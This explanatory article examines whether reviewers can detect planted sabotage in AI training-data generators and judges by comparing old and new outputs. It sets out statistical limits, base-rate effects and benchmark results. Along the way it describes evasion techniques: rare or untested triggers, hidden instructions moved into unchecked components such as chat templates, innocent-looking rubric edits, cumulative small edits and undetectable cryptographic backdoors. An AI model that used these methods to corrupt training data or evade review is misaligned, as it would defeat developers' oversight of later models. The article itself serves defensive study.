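# Planted-Edit Exercises: Can Reviewers Catch Sabotage of AI Data Generators by Comparing Outputs?

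## What a planted-edit exercise tests

A planted-edit exercise tests whether a company could catch sabotage in the systems that produce training data for its AI models. With the company's permission, a red team secretly makes a harmful change to one of these systems. A blue team then reviews the system and tries to find the change, mainly by comparing the system's earlier outputs with its current ones. The method combines two older practices, the mock attacks that security teams stage against their own defences and a software-testing technique in which two versions of a program receive the same input and a tester examines any difference in the results.

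The exercise matters because language models, the systems behind chatbots, increasingly learn from text that other language models write and grade. Anyone who alters how that text is written or graded can influence every model that later trains on it.

### Generators and judges

A generator is a system that writes synthetic training data. It consists of a language model, a prompt (the model's written instructions), sampling settings that control how much the answers vary between runs, and filters that discard some answers. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a comparison of human and machine-made training data, describes a simple generator. A model first writes a message as if from a human user. It then receives a fresh prompt with the conversation so far and writes the assistant's reply. These two steps alternate for up to three turns. In the part of the study on helpful answers, this procedure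 produced 214,528 conversations before filtering.

A judge is a model or classifier that scores, ranks or filters outputs, which determines what another model learns from. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines a common arrangement in which the judge receives a question, two candidate answers and a rubric (a written set of criteria), then picks the better answer. Each choice becomes a training example, and the next model learns to write more like the winners. A single model can both generate training data and judge it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in January 2026 that Claude writes training conversations and responses and also ranks possible responses, all of which can help train later versions of Claude.

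Nobody can read everything a data generator produces. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, describes one pipeline that made about 3.5 million multiple-choice questions with worked answers. At thirty seconds each, one reader would need some 29,000 hours, or nearly fifteen working years. The instructions behind such a corpus are short by comparison. For the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, developers had a model rewrite an entire collection of questions and answers, now roughly 87 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model followed eight prompt templates, one for each combination of four subject categories and two languages. A company that wants to know what its models will learn therefore has good reason to review changes to the templates and leave most of the output unread. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*,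 recommend that more than one person authorise any change to a dataset or to the filters that clean it.

The same leverage lets a small fault spread widely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case. While training a playful "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company used a reward signal (a judge whose scores steer training) that happened to favour metaphors with goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT. The habit grew almost as fast, in relative terms, in samples without the Nerdy instructions, and it entered the training examples for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause. Staff found the cause by comparing outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature versions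 higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. People had first noticed the fault because goblins are conspicuous, whereas a saboteur would choose something less noticeable.

### The differential test

A differential test runs the old and new versions of a system on the same inputs and compares their outputs. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described its use at the computer maker DIGITAL on C compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run. Computers can produce millions of test programs, but working out the right result for each one takes a lot of work. McKeeman instead fed the same test to several compilers. If one gives a different result, the tester may have found a bug, and only those cases need human attention. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, studied the practice at Google, where testers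 compare two versions of the same software, the form that suits a changed generator.

McKeeman warned that two results can differ and both be correct, and that test inputs have to reach deep into the system. Random strings soon stop revealing anything about a compiler because they exercise only its surface. Test cases for a judge can also miss important changes. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested an approval gate that re-ran a judge on labelled cases whenever someone revised the judge's rubric. The gate accepted a revision that changed no verdict on those cases but cut the share of correct work the judge passed elsewhere from 95.8% to 70.8%. A small set of inputs can still detect broad changes. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), re-scoring 20 fixed essays exposed four of five shifts between versions of essay-grading models, though nobody had tried to hide those shifts.

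The same version of a generator will often give different answers to the same input, so a test has to compare groups of answers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts Prompt Detective, a method for deciding from outputs alone whether two system prompts (standing instructions to a model) differ. The tester puts each question to the model several times under each prompt and converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tester then averages the lists for each prompt and measures how similar the two averages are. Next, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and measures the similarity again, repeating this many times. If grouping the answers by prompt gives a lower similarity than nearly all the random splits, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the prompts probably differ.

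That result is of little use to a reviewer deciding whether to approve a change, who already knows that the versions differ and needs to know how. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding this out. The method compares a model's answers before and after an intervention, generates hypotheses about what changed, and tests each hypothesis on new prompts with the labels hidden. It also corrects for the likelihood that a few of many hypotheses will look true by luck. In trials, the method consistently recovered deliberately injected behaviours.

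### One exercise from planting to scoring

For example, a generator might write training conversations between users and an assistant. An engineer submits a declared change, which is the legitimate change that reviewers have to approve. In this case, it adds the line "give shorter answers" to the prompt. The red team has attached a planted edit to it, a hidden instruction that makes the assistant favour Tellworth, a fictional maker of kitchen appliances.

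An organiser who belongs to neither team might begin with forty declared changes and randomly pick twenty to carry a planted edit. The red team writes the edits, confirms that each has its intended effect and gives the organiser a sealed description of how each one works. Both teams work on a copy of the pipeline, as Banerjee and Aarne advise for such attack exercises, so that no contaminated data reaches a real model. The blue team then receives the forty changes in random order, with both versions of the generator for each and a fixed budget of time and runs. It gives every change a suspicion score and a verdict, and names the suspected mechanism for any change it flags. The organiser then opens the sealed descriptions and scores the answers.

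A reviewer may see nothing wrong in the text of the Tellworth change. Anyone who read the file would find a hidden instruction if it stood in the prompt beside the line about length, but an instruction is harder to catch if it sits outside the submitted text or reads like ordinary guidance. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) show how the first can happen in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*. They recorded a digital fingerprint of each listed component of an AI agent and compared the fingerprints after tampering. The check exposed every change to a listed component, but when they altered a sampling setting that was not on the list, a third of the outputs changed and every fingerprint still matched. Ding and colleagues demonstrated the second with rubric edits that read as natural refinements and passed benchmark checks, yet lowered a judge's accuracy on other data by up to 27.9%.

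The paired outputs show more, but the sabotage is hard to spot because the new answers are shorter, so almost every pair differs. Suppose that one conversation in fifty concerns kitchen appliances, and that the altered generator names Tellworth in a fifth of those. A reviewer who reads 500 random pairs will see about two mentions of the company, each in a brief and sensible answer. The topic is a trigger, an input feature that switches on hidden behaviour, and the less often it appears, the more pairs a reviewer needs to read.

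Automated comparison has a similar weakness. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used language models to describe how two models' outputs differed. They were good at spotting changes in response length or tone, but missed a hidden assumption about gender that showed only weakly in the answers. The comparison also relied on general chat prompts, which can miss differences specific to one domain. In the Tellworth case, such a tool would correctly report that answers had become shorter, but it might report nothing else.

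Reviewers can remove the effect of the declared change by adding the line about short answers to the old version themselves, then comparing its outputs with those of the version the engineer submitted. Both versions now write short answers, so the declared change can't explain extra mentions of Tellworth in the submitted version's outputs. This works only if reviewers control every component of their own build and ask both versions about appliances.

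A chatbot trained on the edited data suggests Tellworth to people who want a toaster. Standard tests could easily miss this behavior. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports experiments that instilled targeted social biases in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters through innocuous-looking text, including creative writing and code. The biases could persist without any loss on standard capability benchmarks. A company that discovers the behavior only after training still has to work out which of many changes caused it.

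### Keeping score

Suppose the blue team finishes its forty reviews with these invented results.

| Measure | Meaning | Invented count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or true-positive rate | Share of altered cases that reviewers flag | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of unaltered cases that reviewers flag | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Identification rate | Share of planted edits whose actual mechanism reviewers name | 5 of 20 | 25% |
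| AUROC | Chance that a random altered case is rated more suspicious than a random clean one | 300 of 400 pairs | 0.75 |

AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pairing each of the 20 altered cases with each of the 20 clean ones makes 400 pairs, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the altered case has the higher suspicion score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how high a score must be before reviewers raise an alarm. A team with the same suspicion scores but a lower threshold could flag more of the altered cases by flagging more cases overall, and its AUROC would stay at 0.75. How many of a team's alarms would be real in practice also depends on how common sabotage is among the cases reviewed (the base rate).

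Flagging a case as suspicious is easier than explaining what is wrong with it. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* had AI models and AI-assisted people audit nine machine-learning codebases and sabotaged variants of them. The best auditor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.77 in distinguishing sabotaged codebases from the originals, but its top-ranked fix was right only 42% of the time. This gap matters because a company can block a change on suspicion alone but must know what is wrong to repair a pipeline.

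Identification rates also depend on the rules. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes human auditors who had five guesses at the mechanism, which is more generous than allowing only one. Their instructions also listed what did not count as sabotage, such as messy code or small errors that left the main conclusion intact. Exclusions like these are needed to tell a false alarm from a fair complaint.

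### The missing exercise, and five questions for its neighbours

Nobody appears to have published a study in which a red team planted edits in a generator or judge and reviewers then looked for them with differential tests. Six searches of preprints and one of the wider web, all in December 2026, turned up none.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) sketches contests in which a red team corrupts training data and a blue team tries to detect it. The blue team's methods stay fixed while the red team gains successive advantages, such as practice against those methods or a view of the model's internals during training. Once the red team wins, its strategy stays fixed while the blue team improves. The note reports no results. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund exercises in which security firms try to poison frontier models. Their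 precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, and found the defences inadequate. They would classify the results, so such exercises could take place with little published about them.

The evidence on detection therefore has to come from neighbouring studies, and their numbers mean little without the answers to five questions.

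1. What did the red team alter? Su and colleagues tampered with six components of deployed agents, one at a time. Their standard rule-based check accepted 97.4% of outputs after a change to a software dependency, almost the same as the 97.6% it accepted from the clean system, but only 61.9% when the tampering rewrote finished text. None of these agents was a data generator.

2. What could reviewers compare? *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested filters that look for poison in generated data. A basic word-frequency filter used a general public dataset as its yardstick, while a stronger variant had a clean version of the very dataset under suspicion. Only the clean twin offers the comparison on which a differential test relies.

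3. Were the reviewers blind? People who know that every case contains sabotage search differently, and they cannot raise a false alarm. In an auditing game, a blind exercise, a blue team investigates a system without knowing what the red team did to it. In some of these games the blue team does know that there is something to find; in others it must also work out whether the red team touched the system at all. Some of the nearest studies have no human reviewers: the evaluators that Su and colleagues compared were all software, from fixed rules to an AI judge.

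4. Did the red team know the tests? Ding and colleagues selected their rubric edits for passing a benchmark check, so success against that kind of check was part of the design. A check that the attacker had never seen might have done better. The shifts in *LLM Judges as Raters* lie at the other extreme, since they came from ordinary version changes with no attacker involved.

5. Did the study count false alarms? Su and colleagues asked the model GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that seemed to come from a system departing from its declared policy. It flagged 52.6% of outputs from agents with a tampered prompt, which might pass for a modest success. It also flagged 54.0% of outputs from the clean ones.

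## What comparing outputs can reveal in theory

Su and colleagues prove a theorem that relates a reviewer's chance of success to the number of outputs examined and how far the planted edit shifts those outputs. The theorem applies to any reviewer who judges a system by its outputs, whether a person, a statistical test or an AI judge.

### The theorem

The theorem measures the shift by total variation distance. Suppose a user asks for a toaster recommendation. The clean generator recommends Brand A in 60% of its answers and Brand B in 40%. The altered one recommends Brand A in 50%, Brand B in 35% and Tellworth in 15%. The differences of 10, 5 and 15 percentage points add up to 30, and the total variation distance is half of that, 15 points or 0.15. The sum is halved because it counts each point that moves from one answer to another twice. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023)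 equivalently defines the distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two versions assign to any set of answers. Here that set is the answers recommending Tellworth, which have a probability of 0% in the clean version and 15% in the altered one. The distance is 0 for identical versions and 1 for versions that never give the same answer.

Su and colleagues average this distance over the test inputs and call the result ε. In the earlier example, one conversation in fifty was about kitchen appliances, and the altered generator named Tellworth in a fifth of those. If nothing else differs, ε is 1/50 × 1/5, or 0.004.

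Now let a reviewer draw N test inputs at random and see one output for each, without knowing whether the system is clean or altered. The reviewer's advantage is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The theorem has three parts:

- The advantage is at most N × ε.
- If ε is above zero, a number of samples on the order of 1/ε² is enough to tell the versions apart reliably.
- If ε is zero, the advantage is zero for every N.

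The invented blue team in the scoring table had a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, an advantage of 0.4. If ε is 0.004, no team, however skilled, could achieve that advantage with fewer than 100 outputs per case.

The limit on the advantage follows from a pairing argument. The outputs of the two versions can be paired so that each pair differs with probability ε. Across N samples, the chance of at least one mismatch is at most N × ε, because the chance that any of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. When every pair matches, the reviewer sees the same evidence from both versions and has to give the same verdict, so the reviewer can gain an advantage only when at least one pair differs.

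For the second part, the definition of the distance means that if the versions differ by ε, one must produce some set of inputs and outputs at least ε more often than the other. The reviewer counts how often that set turns up and checks which version's expected frequency is closer. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true one, so (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) samples are enough to keep the chance of error below δ. For ε of 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, that is about 74,000 outputs.

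This proof assumes that the reviewer already knows which set of outputs to count and how often each version should produce them. In a real review, reviewers would spend most of their effort finding that set.

The two bounds are far apart, and where a case falls between them depends on the kind of edit. According to *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022), the number of samples needed scales with the inverse of the squared Hellinger distance, a measure that compares the square roots of probabilities. This squared distance lies between ε² and 2ε. A behaviour that the clean version never shows takes on the order of 1/ε samples to find, while a small change in how often a common behaviour occurs takes closer to 1/ε².

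### Three cases

Suppose the generator already mentions Tellworth favourably in 5% of its answers and the planted edit raises this to 6%. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula from clinical research for the number of observations that each of two groups needs:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The constant 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and 0.842 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 5% to 6%, n is about 8,160 outputs from each version. A reviewer with 500 outputs from each version would expect about 25 mentions in one set and 30 in the other, and would detect the change roughly one time in ten.

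The number of outputs needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 435 outputs per version, but detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% takes about 31,200. A program can easily count the word "Tellworth" in that many answers. Deciding which mentions are favourable requires a classifier, and its mistakes would make the difference harder to detect, so even more outputs would be needed.

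In the second case, the edit acts only on a trigger that appears in one test input in 10,000. The chance that n random inputs all miss it is 0.9999 to the power n, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 inputs, or roughly three divided by the trigger's frequency. Even then, the reviewer may have only one odd answer to notice among 30,000. If the trigger works only a fifth of the time, the reviewer needs about 150,000 inputs for the same chance of seeing the behaviour. A production run of 3.5 million items, the size of the Nvidia question set, would contain about 350 with the trigger.

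Reviewers need far fewer conversations if they guess what the edit concerns. In the original Tellworth example, a reviewer who draws conversations at random needs about 750 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention, while one who asks only about kitchen appliances needs 14. The theorem covers only reviewers who sample at random. Su and colleagues leave for future work the case of reviewers who choose each input based on earlier answers.

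In the third case, the trigger never appears in the test inputs. For example, the generator might promote Tellworth only in Portuguese, while every test is in English. Then ε is zero, and a million more English conversations would not reveal the edit. Su and colleagues point out that for any finite list of tests, some altered system passes all of them. They also built an edit of this kind for their experiments.

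A data generator is in one respect easier to test than a deployed chatbot, because a trigger can affect the training data only if it appears in the production inputs. A saboteur therefore needs a trigger that appears in those inputs but not in the tests. If reviewers draw their test inputs at random from the production inputs, they are likely to miss a trigger only if it is rare. This defence fails if the production inputs don't exist yet, or if the saboteur can add to them after the review.

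### Does the declared change explain all of the difference?

So far the comparison has been between a clean version and an altered one, but in a real review the declared change also shifts the outputs. The line about shorter answers, for example, makes the distance between old and new outputs close to 1 with or without sabotage.

The relevant distance is between the submitted version and one that contains only the declared change. That distance may still be 0.004. Reviewers can sometimes build the second version themselves, as with the added line about short answers. But a declared change might be "make the rubric clearer", which honest engineers would carry out in different ways, each shifting the outputs a little differently.

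Trivial changes to a prompt's wording can shift a language model's answers. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama 3 model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, then asked again with a trivial rewording. The share of "Yes" answers rose from 87.0% to 94.8%. With enough samples, such a difference will be statistically significant on a standard test, even though no user would care about it.

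As a remedy, Acharyya and colleagues propose collecting a set of rewordings that the user regards as equivalent, estimating the "Yes" rate for each, and raising an alarm only if the new wording's rate is far from all of them. A reviewer could do the same with ten honest versions of the clearer rubric and check whether the submitted one falls outside their range. Acharyya and colleagues worked only with yes-or-no answers, and they show that adding more rewordings without more samples of each makes real differences easier to miss, because one poor estimate may fall near the suspect rate. A saboteur could also keep an edit's effect within the honest range. If honest versions mention Tellworth favourably in anywhere from 4% to 7% of answers, this check would miss an edit that raises the rate from 5% to 6%.

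In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) instead set an explicit allowance for change. A scoring program rates each version's answers for one behaviour, such as toxicity. The test measures evidence of a difference by how much money an imaginary gambler has after starting with 1 and betting on how the two versions' scores will differ. The alarm goes off if the gambler reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the versions behave alike. Reviewers can check after every batch and stop when they like without raising the false-alarm rate. To permit some change, the test charges the gambler a fee on each bet, with a larger fee for a larger permitted change.

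When Richter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on five unrelated sets of tasks, all five versions became more toxic. The test detected all five when it was set to tolerate only a small increase in toxicity, but its detection rate fell as the tolerated increase approached the actual one. They say the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on).

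Even in theory, checking whether two sources are close enough takes more samples than checking whether they are identical. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies how many samples it takes to compare two sources that can each produce n different outputs, when nobody knows in advance where they might differ. With the size of the difference fixed and constants ignored, checking whether a source matches a fully known reference takes about √n samples. If both sources are unknown, as with two generators, it takes about n to the power 2/3. Checking whether the sources are close enough, where "close enough" means at most half the difference that would count as too far, takes about n/log n. For a million possible outputs, those figures are roughly 1,000, 10,000 and 72,000. There are vastly more than a million possible conversations, so reviewers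 can't compare them one by one and have to reduce each to a few features, such as its length, its topic or the companies it names.

### Choosing the old version and the features

Every comparison treats some version as trustworthy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) assumes that the tester can run a reference model without limit. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), written for outside users of a commercial model, has an initialization stage before its detection stage. The version running during initialization becomes the standard, so any sabotage already present would count as normal.

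Small edits can add up if a company compares each new version only with the last approved one. Suppose ten successive changes each raise favourable mentions of Tellworth by half a percentage point, from 5% to 10% in all. Detecting any one step with the usual 80% chance would take at least 31,000 outputs per version, while detecting the total change by comparing the last version with the first would take 435. However, a reviewer who compares against the first version has ten declared changes to account for. It makes sense to run both comparisons and to keep a trusted old version for the second.

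Testing many features also creates false alarms. If reviewers test 100 features at the 5% level and nothing has changed, they should expect about five alarms. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of features, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% even if the features are related. The number of outputs needed grows much more slowly than the number of features. To detect the rise from 5% to 6%, reviewers need 8,160 outputs per version with one feature, about 19,400 with a hundred and 30,400 with ten thousand, and they can use the same outputs to test every feature. The greater risk is that the saboteur changed a feature that isn't on the list. Permitting some change in each feature is harder, and Richter and colleagues leave open how to set allowances for several behaviours at once.

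### Backdoors that testers cannot find

The limits so far concern the number and choice of samples. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a computational limit that holds even for testers who choose their inputs freely. An input that exposes the backdoor exists, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computing.

Their first construction works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, in which case the backdoor determines the output. Without the key, a tester who can query both the original and the altered classifier cannot feasibly find any input on which they differ. The proof assumes,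 as most of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

The second construction defeats testers who can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. The saboteur follows the training procedure faithfully and tampers only with its random numbers. This result is much narrower than the first, since it applies only to two simple kinds of network with random features. It also assumes that two mathematical problems are hard to solve, one involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and the other the search for a sparse pattern in noisy data.

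Neither construction concerns a language model that writes training data, though a judge that accepts or rejects examples is a classifier. The signature backdoor would also be an awkward way to corrupt a data pipeline, because ordinary production inputs would almost never contain a valid signature. The saboteur would have to supply inputs as well as alter the model. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a long and inventive search that finds no differences as proof that none exist.

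Reading the change itself avoids these limits on output tests because it doesn't rely on samples. Someone who reads "if the user writes in Portuguese, recommend Tellworth" learns about the trigger without setting it off. In the signature construction, Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model's code. Su and colleagues note that comparing fingerprints of the components also takes no samples and can reveal a changed component even when ε is zero. The comparison can't show whether the change is harmful, though, since a harmless rewording of a prompt also alters the fingerprint.

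Reading the changes also has limits. Edits can be misplaced or look innocent, and a change may be a new set of model weights, which nobody can read. To guard against tampered random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and require proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. This works when an outsider provides only computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the outsider also designs the training.

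### How much one exercise can show

A planted-edit exercise estimates a blue team's detection rate from a sample of edits, usually a small one. Suppose a team catches all 20 planted edits. A team with a true detection rate of 86% would do the same about one time in twenty, so the result supports, with 95% confidence, a rate of at least 86%. The team could still be missing about one edit in seven.

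Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual textbook error bar fails badly here. It has zero width when a system passes every test, as though 20 successes out of 20 proved a success rate of exactly 100%. In their simulations with 100 test items, 95% error bars of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For small samples they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The ranges below use the exact Clopper–Pearson method, which they consider valid but somewhat too wide.

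| Result | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 caught of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 12 caught of 20 | 36% to 81% |
| 4 false alarms in 20 clean cases | 6% to 44% |

A team that catches five edits out of ten might therefore be poor or very good. Comparing two teams or two tools requires even more planted edits. By Hickey and colleagues' formula, showing that a new tool raises the detection rate from 60% to 80% would require about 82 planted edits with the tool and 82 without it.

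Establishing a low false-alarm rate also requires many clean changes. A team with no false alarms in 20 clean changes could still have a true rate of nearly 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would have to review 299 clean changes without a false alarm.

All these figures assume independent cases. Reviewers may learn little more from twenty edits that one red team builds from four ideas than from four edits, because reviewers who see through an idea once will probably do so again. Bowyer and colleagues find the same problem in tests with several questions about one passage, where small samples gave unreliable error bars even after a standard correction for the grouping. Whatever the sample size, the range applies only to edits like those the red team planted, and a saboteur with other methods might have a quite different chance of going undetected.

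### When sabotage is rare

Half of the changes in the invented exercise carried a planted edit, but almost none would in a real company. Suppose that one change in 1,000 is sabotaged, and that reviewers flag 50% of sabotaged changes and 1% of clean ones. Of 100,000 changes, 100 are sabotaged, and reviewers flag 50 of them. They also flag 999 of the 99,900 clean changes, so only 50 of their 1,049 flags, or about 5%, are correct.

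Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any rates. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The next table keeps the base rate at one in 1,000 and varies the other two rates. The last row uses the invented blue team's rates.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags per 100,000 changes | False flags per 100,000 changes | Share of flags that are correct |
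|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 60% | 20% | 60 | 19,980 | 0.3% |

Perfect detection barely doubles the share of correct flags, while a tenfold cut in false alarms raises it sevenfold. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. In the exercise, 12 of the invented blue team's 16 flags were correct. At a base rate of one in 1,000, only about one flag in 334 would be correct, and the team would be stopping a fifth of all the company's changes. Even this calculation assumes that reviewers stay as alert when sabotage is rare, which human searchers often don't.

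A review can be useful even when few of its flags are correct. In the first row of the table, a flagged change is almost 50 times as likely to be sabotaged as an unreviewed one, which could justify a slower second check. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would leave 25 sabotaged changes and about 10 clean ones, so 71% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the two checks together would catch only a quarter of the sabotage. Their mistakes are also hard to make independent, since an honest change with strange side effects could easily be flagged by both.

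## Experiments that compare a clean and an altered system

Su and colleagues built a benchmark called DIB-Bench to measure how often evaluators notice tampering in practice. The six alterations mentioned earlier replaced an AI agent's model, added an unauthorised instruction to its prompt, made a restricted tool appear safe, inserted instructions into its document lookup, changed a software dependency and rewrote the agent's finished text. The clean agent and the six altered ones each did 120 tasks, such as answering from a supplied text, choosing a tool and refusing to reveal a secret. Nine runs over three pairs of models gave 7,560 outputs, or 1,080 for each version of the agent.

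### Scoring outputs one version at a time

Most of the evaluators in DIB-Bench did not compare versions. They looked at one output at a time and decided whether it was acceptable.

| Evaluator | Clean outputs accepted | Altered outputs accepted (average of six) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 |
| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small language model | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 |
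| GPT-5-nano | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 |

Acceptance of altered outputs rose from 88.6% under the standard rules to 94.1% under GPT-5-nano, and Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators miss more tampering. They argue that a capable evaluator is better at recognising correct answers, which an altered agent usually gives. This is a good reason not to rely on quality scores, but accepting a correct answer is not really a mistake. The changed dependency, for instance, barely affected the outputs, so an evaluator had no reason to reject them. The trend is also based on only two language models, and GPT-5-nano ran with minimal reasoning.

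The same scores are much more useful when a reviewer compares them across versions. GPT-5-nano rejected about 3 of the 1,080 clean outputs, but about 54 after the change to the tools, 58 after the change to the document lookup and 244 after the change that rewrote finished text. Anyone who compared these counts would suspect a change, even though the agents with altered tools or document lookup would easily pass a rule requiring 80% acceptable outputs. The comparison would probably still miss the tampered prompt, with six or seven rejections, and the changed dependency, with about three.

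The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of evaluator. The standard rules rejected every rewritten output on tasks about secrets, but accepted nearly all outputs on tasks that didn't involve the altered behaviour. Acceptance also fell after a large drop in ability, to 85.6% when a model with 1.5 billion parameters replaced one with 7 billion. But when a Qwen model replaced a Llama model of similar size, acceptance rose from 92.8% to 100%, so a reviewer who watched only for falling quality would have missed the substitution.

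When Su and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering instead of judging quality, it flagged about half of the outputs, whether clean or tampered. It had no clean answers to compare them with, so it had to guess what normal output looked like.

### What direct comparison adds, and where it fails

A direct comparison of old and new outputs would have exposed the changes made in two further tests. The first, described earlier, altered a sampling setting and changed a third of the outputs. In the second, Su and colleagues added an instruction to the chat template, the fixed text that wraps each conversation before it reaches the model, and 77.5% of the outputs changed. The standard rules still accepted 93.3% of the outputs in the first test and 90.0% in the second.

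The comparison was easy because the clean agent ran at temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Most generators of training data run at higher temperatures to get variety, so reviewers would need the statistical tests described earlier. The number of changed outputs also doesn't measure harm, since the new sampling setting changed outputs simply by making the agent's answers more random.

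Comparison failed to detect an instruction that Su and colleagues planted to act only if a trigger appeared in the user's message. On the ordinary tasks, which never contained the trigger, the altered agent always made the same decision as the clean one. On 58 tasks with the trigger, 81.0% of the outputs were harmful, meaning the agent broke a policy or leaked a secret. The same edit produced harmful outputs in 48.3% of triggered tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and in 100% with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Su and colleagues think this suggests that more capable models carry out hidden instructions more reliably, though three models are limited evidence.

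They also treat the identical decisions as proof that ordinary outputs had not shifted at all, which would make the edit undetectable under their theorem. The measurement doesn't quite establish that, because two answers can reach the same decision in different words. The decisions also didn't always match on every ordinary task, though they matched on at least 96.6% of them across the three models. Comparing the full texts might have revealed a trace of the edit, but reviewers can't count on a saboteur leaving one.

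### Fingerprints of the components

The fingerprint check, which compares short codes computed from each component's contents, did not flag the clean agent, and it detected the triggered instruction when it was in the prompt. Su and colleagues then moved that instruction to the chat template, which was not on their list of components to check. All fingerprints and ordinary decisions still matched, but 86.2% of the triggered outputs were harmful. Adding the template to the list would let the check detect this change.

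Harmless changes also trigger the check, including a minor software update that changed no decision in 120 tasks. This makes the check less useful for reviewing a declared change. In the Tellworth example, the engineer has said that the prompt will change, so its fingerprint will change with or without sabotage. If every other fingerprint matches, the reviewer can concentrate on the prompt, provided that the list is complete and nobody has forged it. DIB-Bench didn't include forgery, which might be possible for an insider who maintains the build system. Signed build records, or hardware that certifies what is running, would make forgery harder.

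Su and colleagues also tried to identify the underlying model from its answers to 40 selected questions. They picked the correct model out of three 76.7% of the time. This method can detect a substituted model, but not an altered prompt or tool, because the model stays the same.

### Detecting a changed prompt from its outputs

*Don't Change My View* applied the statistical test described earlier to system prompts with planted ideological edits. In one experiment, the edit made the model a follower of Christianity or another religion. In a harder one, the edit made the model believe a conspiracy theory and told it to let the belief guide its answers without mentioning it. The test questions were about religion or politics in general, never the particular theory. A final experiment used the longer system prompt of xAI's Grok 4.

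| Planted edit | Models tested | Altered pairs detected | False alarms on identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | 3 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Conspiracy theory | 3 | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Grok 4 prompt | 1 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Together these give a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of under 3%, among the best results in this literature. But the conditions were favourable. Each edit gave the model a whole new outlook, and the questions concerned the area it affected. The clean pairs used exactly the same prompt twice, so the experiment didn't measure how often the test would flag a harmless rewording. If every case included a declared change, the test would probably raise an alarm nearly every time.

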